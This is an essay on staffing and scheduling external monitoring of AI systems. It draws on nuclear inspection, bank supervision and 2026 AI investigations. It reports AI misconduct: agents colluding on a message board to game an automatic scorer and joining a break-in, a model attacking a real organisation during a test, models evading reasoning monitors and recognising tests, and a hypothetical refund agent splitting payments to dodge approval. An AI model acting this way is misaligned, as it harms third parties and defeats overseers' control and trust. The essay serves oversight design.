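If the team has only 30 days, the riskiest system gets 26.5 days and the middle one gets 3.5. The lowest-risk system gets no time unless the budget exceeds 69 days. An operator with a small budget should therefore accept that some systems will have no outside monitoring.

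### Where the rule breaks down

Small errors in the risk estimates don't matter much, because the rule depends on the logarithm of each estimate. If a system is twice as risky as the team thought, it should get about seven more days at the same *m*. Large errors can make the split worse than equal shares. Suppose the system rated 1 should have been rated 100. The split of 100 days that looked best then leaves 36 units of undetected harm, while equal shares would have left 7.5.

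The rule also assumes that problems are equally hard to find in every system. The riskiest system is probably the most complicated, so *c* might be 50 days there and 10 for the others. The best split then gives it 89 days, the middle system 11 and the lowest-risk system none. About 17 units of harm remain undetected in the riskiest system, compared with 3.4 in the middle one. The team accepts this difference because a day on the riskiest system now achieves much less.

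Koopman's formula also leaves out start-up time. A team spends its first days getting accounts, reading documents and learning who does what. If that takes a week, the 3.5 days that the 30-day plan gives the middle system are wasted. The team would do better to skip that system this year and give it a proper visit next year.

If the bank and the hospital use the same underlying model, a flaw the team finds at the bank may also exist at the hospital, so the team has reason to start with whatever the systems share. Finally, the formula counts harm as prevented once the team finds the problem, which is true only if the operator then fixes it.

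### Why more coverage may not deter

Koopman's formula assumes that the search does not affect how many failures there are to find, as if they were objects lying on the seabed. But a company that knows a system gets no outside monitoring may take less care with it.

Game theorists study this as the *inspection game*. Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping a safety test, and the early release is worth 100 million dollars. If it is caught, it suffers a penalty. Skipping the test stops being worthwhile only when

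probability of detection × penalty > gain

If the penalty is 500 million dollars, the team needs a detection probability above 20 percent. If it is 50 million, the team would need a probability above 200 percent, which is impossible, so a company that cares only about money would skip the test even if outsiders watched everything it did.

The team also does better if it commits to its checks in advance. If it decided each month whether to check, it would be tempted to stop whenever the company seemed to behave, which would give the company a reason to cheat again. In the example with the 500-million-dollar penalty, a published commitment to check, say, 25 percent of releases, chosen at random, deters cheating all year. The contract should therefore set a minimum level of coverage that neither side can reduce when no problems are apparent.

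Voluntary schemes have weak penalties. A company that breaks a promise may lose some customers, staff and goodwill, but nobody fines it. For example, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic now says in the filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications. The crossing is known because Anthropic disclosed it. The company may well do everything it planned, but no penalty follows automatically if it is late.

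The listing could help a little, because investors can sue over false statements in such filings. Stronger options are fines set by law, or a contract under which a failed check automatically delays a release. A bank could agree, for example, that a clerk must approve every payment its refund agent makes until the external team confirms a fix. The extra work each day would give the bank a reason to fix the problem quickly.

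Deterrence is also a reason to give every system some coverage. In the 30-day example, giving five days to the lowest-risk system would raise the undetected harm from about 15 to about 19 units. Short unannounced visits to systems chosen at random would take less time away from the other systems and might deter just as well, because the gain from cutting corners on a low-risk system is usually small.

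### Six people in a frontier laboratory

Jacob Krell's objection that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory comes partly from experience. He told Global Security Mag that when two security auditors examine a large organisation, they make real findings in the areas they have time to reach, but any assurance they appear to give about the rest is really sampling error.

A small team's coverage is limited, but it can still test selected claims thoroughly. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and it invited METR to examine the claim that its models had not reached the threshold. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company on this one question, with access to internal test scores, information about how Anthropic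 trains its models, and interviews with the people who build them. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The claim was true, but readers of the August report could not have known how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

METR's best estimate was that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he read the test scores as showing a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's estimate did not rest mainly on the scores, which were the only part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. Outsiders can't settle this argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration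 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So the public may have to rely on the team's judgement even when a claim has been thoroughly tested.

Testing one claim also took a lot of staff time, 44 person-weeks if all four researchers worked full time. At that rate, a team of six could test about six claims a year if it did nothing else.

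It matters a great deal who picks the claims to test. Suppose a company makes 60 safety claims and the team tests six at random. If ten of the claims are false, the team has about a 68 percent chance of testing at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 10 percent, and in the inspection game the penalty must then exceed ten times the gain to deter the lie. A six-person team can therefore expose a company that is careless in general, but will probably miss a single lie. If the company chooses the six claims, the team can't reliably expose even general carelessness. The team's report should also list the claims it did not test, so that readers don't assume those claims passed.

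Krell's advice to embed more staff over time is sound mainly because more capable models may hide their failures better, and if *c* doubles, the time the team needs doubles too. The allocation rule suggests only a fairly gentle increase for higher risk alone, since a tenfold rise in risk adds about 23 days per system when *c* is 10.

### When nobody can measure the risk well

Estimates of what frontier models can do have become less certain as the models have improved. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).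 METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person.

If risk grew in proportion to the time horizon, which is a crude assumption, it would be 12 times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom. Under the allocation rule with *c* = 10, the top would then require 25 more days of monitoring than the bottom.

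METR's attempt to catch up, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a yearly audit like the one in Illinois could be badly out of date before the next one begins.

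The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

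The trend in models' time horizons is easier to trust than any single model's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, each model's time horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. An external team can therefore use the trend to schedule its next tests, but should be wary of basing its staffing on one model's score.

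Figures from real work are much lower. OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. They succeed in 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involve code for running and serving models. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing. His point is good, but OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. If staff hand over harder work each month, the success rate will understate the progress.

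The capability estimate a monitoring team should use depends on the harm. Hacking resembles a benchmark task, because an attacker knows at once whether the attack worked. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A team that relied on success rates from office work would have badly underestimated this risk. A lasting rogue deployment requires more judgement, since the agents must stay hidden and predict what investigators will do. METR's *Progress Report* found agents significantly weaker at those skills this spring. For now, a team can probably spend more time watching for hacking than searching for a well-hidden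 rogue deployment, though it shouldn't stop searching.

Even good test results show only the minimum a model can do, as AISI stressed about its own test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, therefore expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. METR also warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some releases late or skip them.

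An external team still has to choose a number of days, and it should base that number on the average harm across the possibilities, which gives a lot of weight to the worst ones. In the earlier three-system example, suppose the system rated 1 has a one-in-eleven chance of really being a 100. Its average harm is 10, so it should get 26 of the 100 days instead of 10. Better still, the team could first spend ten days testing whether it is a 1 or a 100. If those days settled the question, the expected undetected harm would fall from about 2.3 to 2.0 units, even with only 90 days left for monitoring. If the tests might not settle it, perhaps because the model recognises them, the team should spend fewer days on them and keep the 26 days in its plan.

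## When coverage should be raised or lowered

An external team plans its work from what it knows about a system on one date. If the bank later lets its refund agent pay out up to 10,000 dollars without a clerk, the 20 days a year that suited the old agent will probably be too few. Someone has to notice the change, decide how to respond, and later decide when the extra work can stop.

### Settling the response in advance

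The operator and the external team should agree beforehand on what triggers a change in coverage, who decides, how coverage changes, when the change must be made, and which test the system must pass before coverage returns to normal.

At the bank, the request to raise the agent's limit would trigger extra coverage. The external team's lead decides on the response, because the department that runs the agent wants the higher limit. She adds five days of testing, which must end before the new limit takes effect. After that, a clerk checks every refund above 1,000 dollars until 300 in a row have been correct. An agent that got one in 100 wrong would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Without a stopping rule, the checks would probably either go on for years or stop when the clerk got busy.

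The same approach works for other triggers. The details here are illustrative:

| Trigger | Change in coverage | Deadline | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or tool permission | Repeat the main tests and read more sessions | Before the change goes live | After a month of real use without new kinds of failure |
| Capability threshold | Deeper access and more staff days | Before anyone uses the model more widely | None, since the higher level is the new normal |
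| Serious incident | An inquiry with access to logs and staff | Outsiders start within three days | After the team has tested the fix and searched for similar cases |
| Missed fix | Weekly checks and tighter limits on the system | The day after the fix was due | After the team has tested the fix |
| Restricted access | The team lists the claims it can no longer check and looks for other evidence | Within a week | After the team has examined the records it missed |
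| Use doubles | A larger sample and more reviewers | Within a month | None, unless use falls again |

Restricted access belongs on the list of reasons to raise coverage because an operator could otherwise reduce the team's coverage by withholding logs. The operator may have an innocent reason, such as a move to new software, but the team still can't see what happened during that period.

Either the monitoring team or the operator should be able to raise coverage alone, but both should have to agree to lower it. An unnecessary increase wastes a few days of work, whereas an unwise reduction may leave a serious failure undetected. The operator will worry about the bill, so the contract could let the lead add up to ten days a year without the board's approval.

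Laws provide some triggers, but they can miss models used internally. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a model is placed on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research model. A contract with an external team should therefore apply the same triggers to internal models.

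### How American nuclear inspectors respond to poor performance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used written rules to adjust its inspections since 2000. Two resident inspectors work at each operating plant all year. They and visiting specialists carry out a *baseline* programme of inspections, which every plant receives however good its record. Plants also report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

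The NRC gives each inspection finding and indicator a colour according to its importance for safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The colours determine the plant's column in a table called the *action matrix*. This is a simplified version of the matrix in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

| Column | Results | What the NRC adds to the baseline |
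|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green, apart from white findings the plant discovered itself | No extra inspection programme |
| 2 | Other white results | An inspection of the plant's analysis of the causes and its repairs |
| 3 | One yellow | A broader inspection, which includes an independent check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several yellow or one red | A review of the plant's wider weaknesses and safety culture, a letter that records its commitments, and a meeting with the commissioners |
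| 5 | Unacceptable performance | An order to shut down |

A plant can't leave a column just by waiting. If a white indicator turns green before the inspectors have done their extra inspection, perhaps because an old failure no longer counts in the calculation, the NRC opens a substitute white finding, and the plant stays in Column 2 until it passes the inspection. A plant in Column 4 must also meet the conditions in its letter, and the NRC can keep some extra oversight for up to two years after the plant leaves that column. An AI operator could copy this rule. If a model stops issuing double refunds for a month, the team should still find out why before it reduces coverage.

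The plant also can't delay a finding's effect by disputing it. A finding counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors raised it, even if the NRC decides its colour months later, and it still counts during an appeal.

NRC staff can depart from the matrix, but the agency's executive director must approve each exception, and the NRC publishes the reasons. The NRC lists 23 exceptions since 2000. In 2015, for example, it treated the Monticello plant as a Column 2 case rather than a Column 4 one. Because these decisions are published, the public can criticise them. When an AI company decides to bring in fewer external monitors, the public may never hear that it considered bringing in more.

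Extra inspection can uncover problems that the first findings only hinted at. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an American advocacy group, describes how the owner of a plant in Arizona blamed its first poor results on isolated events and statistical anomalies. The added inspectors then found several more "isolated occurrences". The plant dropped further through the columns, and the owner replaced its senior management. But inspectors who spend more time at a plant will find more problems even if the plant is no worse than others. An AI company that admits more outsiders will probably have more published failures, so comparisons between companies should account for how closely outsiders examined each one.

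The matrix can respond only to problems that the indicators and inspectors pick up. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had only green results at the start of 2002 and shut down that quarter. Acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. This is another reason for an external team to keep reading some unflagged sessions.

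### The NRC's cuts in 2026

The NRC always keeps a baseline of inspections, but it is now making that baseline much smaller. In March 2026 it approved changes that, together with earlier and related ones, cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. In April it voted to roughly halve the resources for security inspections. It is keeping the two resident inspectors. The NRC says that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little.

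Some of the cuts follow this reasoning better than others. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes them in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). NRC staff proposed merging the engineering inspections into a single annual one, and the commissioners decided to hold it only every three years. The team that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems will shrink from four people to two and come every three years instead of every two. Inspections of that kind had produced more findings than any other, so a lack of findings is not a good reason for cutting them.

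The NRC also changed the matrix so that white findings a plant discovers itself no longer move it out of Column 1, though inspectors still follow them up. This seems sensible, because a plant that expects punishment for every problem it reports has a reason not to look. An AI operator that reports its own minor failures should get similar treatment. The NRC's other change, to stop moving plants into Column 3 for several white results together, is riskier. Five small failures may be unrelated, but they may also share a cause, such as managers who ignore warnings.

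Good results under the old baseline can't show how plants will perform with 38 percent fewer inspection hours, because the inspections may have contributed to those results. The review that the commissioners ordered for 24 months after the new engineering inspections begin will help. Cutting the hours first at a randomly chosen half of the plants would have shown more. Future changes will also get less scrutiny because, according to Morgan Lewis, the staff can now make most of them without a vote and may announce them in notes that the agency doesn't always release.

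AI operators have a weaker case for similar cuts. A reactor changes little in twenty years, so its record is some evidence of how it will perform next year. But a coding agent may run on a new model every few months, and a clean record with the old model is only modest evidence about the new one.

### Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its supervisors

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. In April the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, published a review of its own supervision of the bank. The bank's assets had grown from 71 billion dollars in 2019 to 211 billion in 2021. The Fed's trigger for changing supervision was 100 billion dollars in assets, above which a bank comes under a different team and stricter rules. The Fed moved Silicon Valley Bank to that team in 2021.

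The response came slowly. The stricter rules had long transition periods, and the bank would not have faced the Fed's own stress test until 2024. In the summer of 2022, the new supervisors rated the bank's governance and controls as poor and began drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix them. The bank failed more than seven months later, before they had delivered the agreement. At the time, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks.

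The Fed blamed the bank's management first, but it also found that its own supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and hadn't made it fix known problems quickly enough. Some staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Warning signs look clearer in a review written after a failure than they did beforehand, but the growth was in the bank's public accounts, and the supervisors had written the 31 warnings themselves.

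The Fed had no deadline for its own staff and no rule for missed fixes. An external team could agree, for example, that a third overdue repair doubles the team's days on site and freezes the system's permissions, without a new assessment. The case also makes the NRC's latest change look unwise, since a long list of moderate warnings was one of the clearest signs of trouble at the bank.

### How often to review a system that keeps improving

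Silicon Valley Bank's assets doubled about every 15 months. AI models' time horizons, one measure of their capability, have recently doubled about every four months. If capability doubles every *d* months, then after *T* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

With *d* = 4, a team that returns after a year finds the system 2^3 = 8 times further along. To review it once per doubling, the team must return every four months.

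The public still sees old evidence, because a team needs time to write and publish. If reviews happen every *T* months and publication takes *L* months, the newest published evidence is *T* + *L* months old just before the next report appears. With a review every four months, a publication delay of two months and a doubling time of four months, the system is by then 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times further along than the version in the report. To keep that factor at two, the team would have to review the system every two months or publish immediately. It can at least tell the operator what it finds on the same day.

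More frequent visits waste more time than they seem to. If the team has 20 days a year and loses the first two days of each visit to start-up work, one visit leaves 18 useful days, three leave 14, and six leave only 8. This is a good argument for remote monitoring or staff on site when a system changes quickly, because continuous coverage avoids repeating the start-up work.

Risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to capability. A refund agent that can work alone for eight hours instead of one is hardly more dangerous if it still does only five-minute refunds. A new permission can raise the risk immediately, even if the agent's capability hasn't changed. A fixed schedule therefore can't replace the triggers, but it is still worth having because a team may not notice that a threshold has been crossed until its next tests.

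For most operators, a short review every four months and a deep one every year is a reasonable compromise. In the short review, the monitoring team would repeat the main tests, list what has changed and decide whether to do the deep review early.

### Two field experiments on inspection

California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in high-risk industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency didn't choose. Relative to the others, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales.

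Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who had also tested the new way of paying auditors in Gujarat, ran a second experiment with the same regulator, on inspections by its own staff. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how they doubled the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen group among 960 plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better.

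The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited about half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it suspected most ten times. It kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of them. The researchers used a statistical model based on the experiment to estimate that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator knew too little about which plants were dirty, so better measurements would have helped it choose.

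The two results are fairly consistent. The California study measured the effect of receiving an inspection instead of none, and inspectors there could fine a firm for ordinary violations. In Gujarat, the extra visits added to a system that already concentrated on the worst plants, and a moderate polluter had little to fear from one more visit.

An external team should therefore give every system some random checks and send extra staff where evidence suggests a problem. With 100 days, it might assign 20 to random checks and reserve 80 for responding to triggers. If a year passes with few triggers, it can hand back some of the 80 but should keep the 20, because random checks also test whether the triggers are missing problems. Extra monitoring that finds problems but leads to no consequences will probably achieve as little as the extra visits in Gujarat.

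Neither experiment involved AI. There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial of inspections to be useful, but enough hospitals and banks run similar agents for such a trial.

### Outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in

After an incident, a company may need many more outsiders for a short time. The inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a small example. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to carry it out and decided what it would cover.

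*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend only two days on its premises, but invited them back twice because the first data was incomplete. On the last visit, in mid-August, they received a fuller set of transcripts, which METR says greatly strengthened the report.

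For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and could talk to staff. Working eight hours a day for six days, they would have had 144 hours in total, or less than seven minutes per transcript, which helps to explain why they relied so heavily on AI agents. According to comments on the investigation on the forum LessWrong, it used about 400,000 dollars' worth of tokens, which OpenAI supplied. The main AI reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. An investigator should use a different developer's model for at least a sample of transcripts, in case models judge those from the same developer too leniently.

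The three established quite a lot about what the agents did and why. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used a message board to help one another cheat on a test, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is somewhat reassuring, though it doesn't make the attack acceptable. Knowing the agents' motives also gives OpenAI a better idea of what to fix than a count of the damage would.

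The investigators could not judge how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned repairs were adequate, because OpenAI's terms excluded these questions. They also could not question the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. Almost all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, but Greenblatt notes that agents had used such message boards in training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

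The investigators published plenty that was embarrassing for OpenAI, and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A LessWrong commenter therefore went too far in writing that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI controlled access and redactions. The complaint about the scope is much stronger, because outsiders who see only one week can't tell whether it was unusual, even though they can explain what happened in it.

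OpenAI also called in the outside investigators late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that came before the attack. If the first unauthorised message board in May had triggered even a small outside inquiry, the investigators would have had about two months to find the pattern. Sending three people to OpenAI after every oddity would be unworkable, so one outsider could first spend two days reading transcripts and call for more people if she finds the behaviour elsewhere.

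According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has similarly proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them. The proposal still needs a definition of "serious" that the company can't change after an incident, and a deadline for giving investigators access.

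### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had attacked a real organisation during a test. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four, as reported in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. No findings from that investigation seem to have appeared by late November.

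On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, but this review was separate and much more limited, and it can't replace an inquiry into the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

The newly disclosed incident had happened in January, about eight months earlier. An incident can trigger extra coverage only after someone finds it, so after each discovery the team should search old records for similar cases, going back at least to when the company began running the same kind of test.

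Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, believed the real system was part of the exercise. In its reasoning, the model rarely considered (about 1 percent of the time) that the target might belong to an unrelated third party. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, partly because the model had tried eight times to abandon the task. Anthropic also says that many such behaviours have changed considerably in later models. METR could check this claim by comparing how older and newer models behave in a copy of the same situation that is isolated from the outside world.

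The contractor Irregular built the tests in all four incidents, and mistakes in their setup gave the models internet access. The extra coverage should therefore include the test environments and the contractor as well as the models. Anthropic can relax it once outsiders have tried to reach the internet from a fair sample of those environments and failed. It should restore the coverage whenever someone changes how the environments are built.

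## How findings are reported and acted on

When an external team finds a serious problem, nothing changes unless someone at the operator accepts the finding and funds a repair. An outsider then has to check that the repair works.

### From a finding to a fix

Suppose the bank's external team notices that the refund agent has begun to split large refunds. For example, when the bank owes a customer 1,500 dollars, the agent pays 900 and then 600, so that neither payment needs a clerk's approval. It does this with about one large refund in 50. The team tells the bank's engineers the same day, and explains how to reproduce the behaviour, how serious it seems and what the team still doesn't know.

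Several people then have to respond. The deadlines here are illustrative, and an agent that can run commands on a developer's servers would need much shorter ones:

| Who receives the finding | What has to happen | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | They reproduce the problem or dispute it in writing, and limit the damage | Two working days | The external team repeats its test |
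| Management | One named manager takes responsibility for the fix and sets a date | One week | The external team tests the fix |
| The board's risk committee | It rules on disputed findings and overdue fixes | 30 days | The team's lead reports to it directly |
| The regulator | It receives the serious findings and can order a repair | The legal deadline | Its own examiners |
| The public | The bank publishes each serious finding with its reply | 90 days | Other researchers, if they can see the evidence |

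The engineers will probably write a filter that adds up all of a customer's refunds on one day. The agent may then spread its payments over two days, so the team should test what the agent does as well as whether the filter works. If the agent still split one in 50 large refunds, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 150 test complaints without splitting any. The complaints have to be new, because a developer that retrains the model on the old ones may teach it to behave well only on those. If the team designed the filter, someone from another organisation should run the test. The finding stays open until the test is done, even if the engineers have closed their own ticket.

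Management may decide to leave a problem unfixed because the repair would cost more than the losses. That can be sensible, but the decision should have an end date. The board should also see all such decisions together, because small risks that managers accept separately can add up to a risk the board would have refused.

The lead should meet the board's committee without managers present, because a manager who summarises the finding can turn "the agent avoids the clerk" into "an issue with refund sizes" without saying anything false.

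The bank also has a regulator that can order it to fix a problem if the board does nothing. Frontier developers in the United States have no such regulator. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators have less power than the companies they assess.

### OpenAI's summer pilot

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its internal monitoring. The researchers found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, according to CNA. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards.

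METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's patches when they published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. A patch can block the exact route a tester used and leave a similar one open, and the engineer who wrote it is badly placed to notice, though OpenAI may well have fixed everything. The reviewers had also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so new gaps may have appeared since. A retest would probably have taken the same two people a few days. If METR's second assessment of the monitors goes ahead, it should start by retesting the old findings.

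The public received only a broad summary. That was reasonable while any weakness might still be open, because an attacker could use the details, and so could an AI agent that found them on the web. That reason no longer applies once an outsider has confirmed the fix. A contract could let the reviewers publish the details at that point, or after 90 days if the company has not allowed a retest.

OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. This restriction is much harder to defend, because disclosing that passages were removed would not help an attacker, and without that disclosure readers can't tell whether the summary is complete. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

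### Testing the developer's claims

Companies and evaluators often disagree about whether a finding is a problem. Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI makes this less likely by starting from the company's claims. OpenAI states what it believes about its models, for example that they have not attempted subversion during internal use, and Apollo looks for evidence for or against each claim. In its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo promises two public reports. One will cover what training rewarded, and the other will cover tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

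A single clear attempt at subversion would refute OpenAI's claim about internal use, and because the claim is in writing, OpenAI could not reply that it had never expected perfection. Confirming the claim is much harder, since an unread transcript could contain an attempt even if every transcript read so far was clean.

The wording of a claim matters too. OpenAI also claims that training did not encourage subversion. Suppose Apollo finds that 40 of a million training tasks rewarded the model for hiding an error. OpenAI and Apollo should agree on whether that would count as encouraging subversion before anyone looks at the data, because afterwards each will prefer the answer that suits it. A bank can make a more precise claim, such as that its agent issues at most one wrong refund in 10,000 tasks. About 30,000 tasks without a wrong refund would support that claim fairly well.

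Claims are also of little use if the team can't see the relevant evidence. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result. If that happens, Apollo should report the claim as untested, and OpenAI should not be able to cite the assessment in support of it.

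Apollo Research would like outsiders to examine whole training runs, including how the developer responded to warning signs, in what it calls a training-run assessment. Unlike a test of the finished model, this would cover how the developer fixed a flaw as well as the flaw itself. For example, if an engineer saw a model hiding its errors in March and changed the reward in April, the assessors could compare checkpoints from before and after the change.

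### Is the science ready for verification?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI. Cotra argues that these claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the test.

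She wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means. She also expects companies to benefit, because they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail for others to copy the methods. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could join the argument over standards.

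Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. If a team reports only that the risk is low, readers can't tell whether it was thorough or favoured the operator.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows why the evidence matters. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, but not that Anthropic was wrong about them. This was partly because a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions, which a reader who knew only the headline result could not have done.

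Evidence without claims doesn't require any particular response. A contract can set a deadline for repairing a false claim, but can't easily set one for responding to forty pages of transcripts. Cotra is probably right about loss of control, where nobody yet knows which claims would be worth verifying. For the bank's refund agent, the claims are precise and the methods are ordinary, so Apollo's design should work well. Even frontier developers should keep stating claims, preferably with numbers, so that outsiders have something to check.

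### What a company may remove from a report

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

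Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said returning evaluators control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish, though it still approves reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The summer pilot did not follow that practice.

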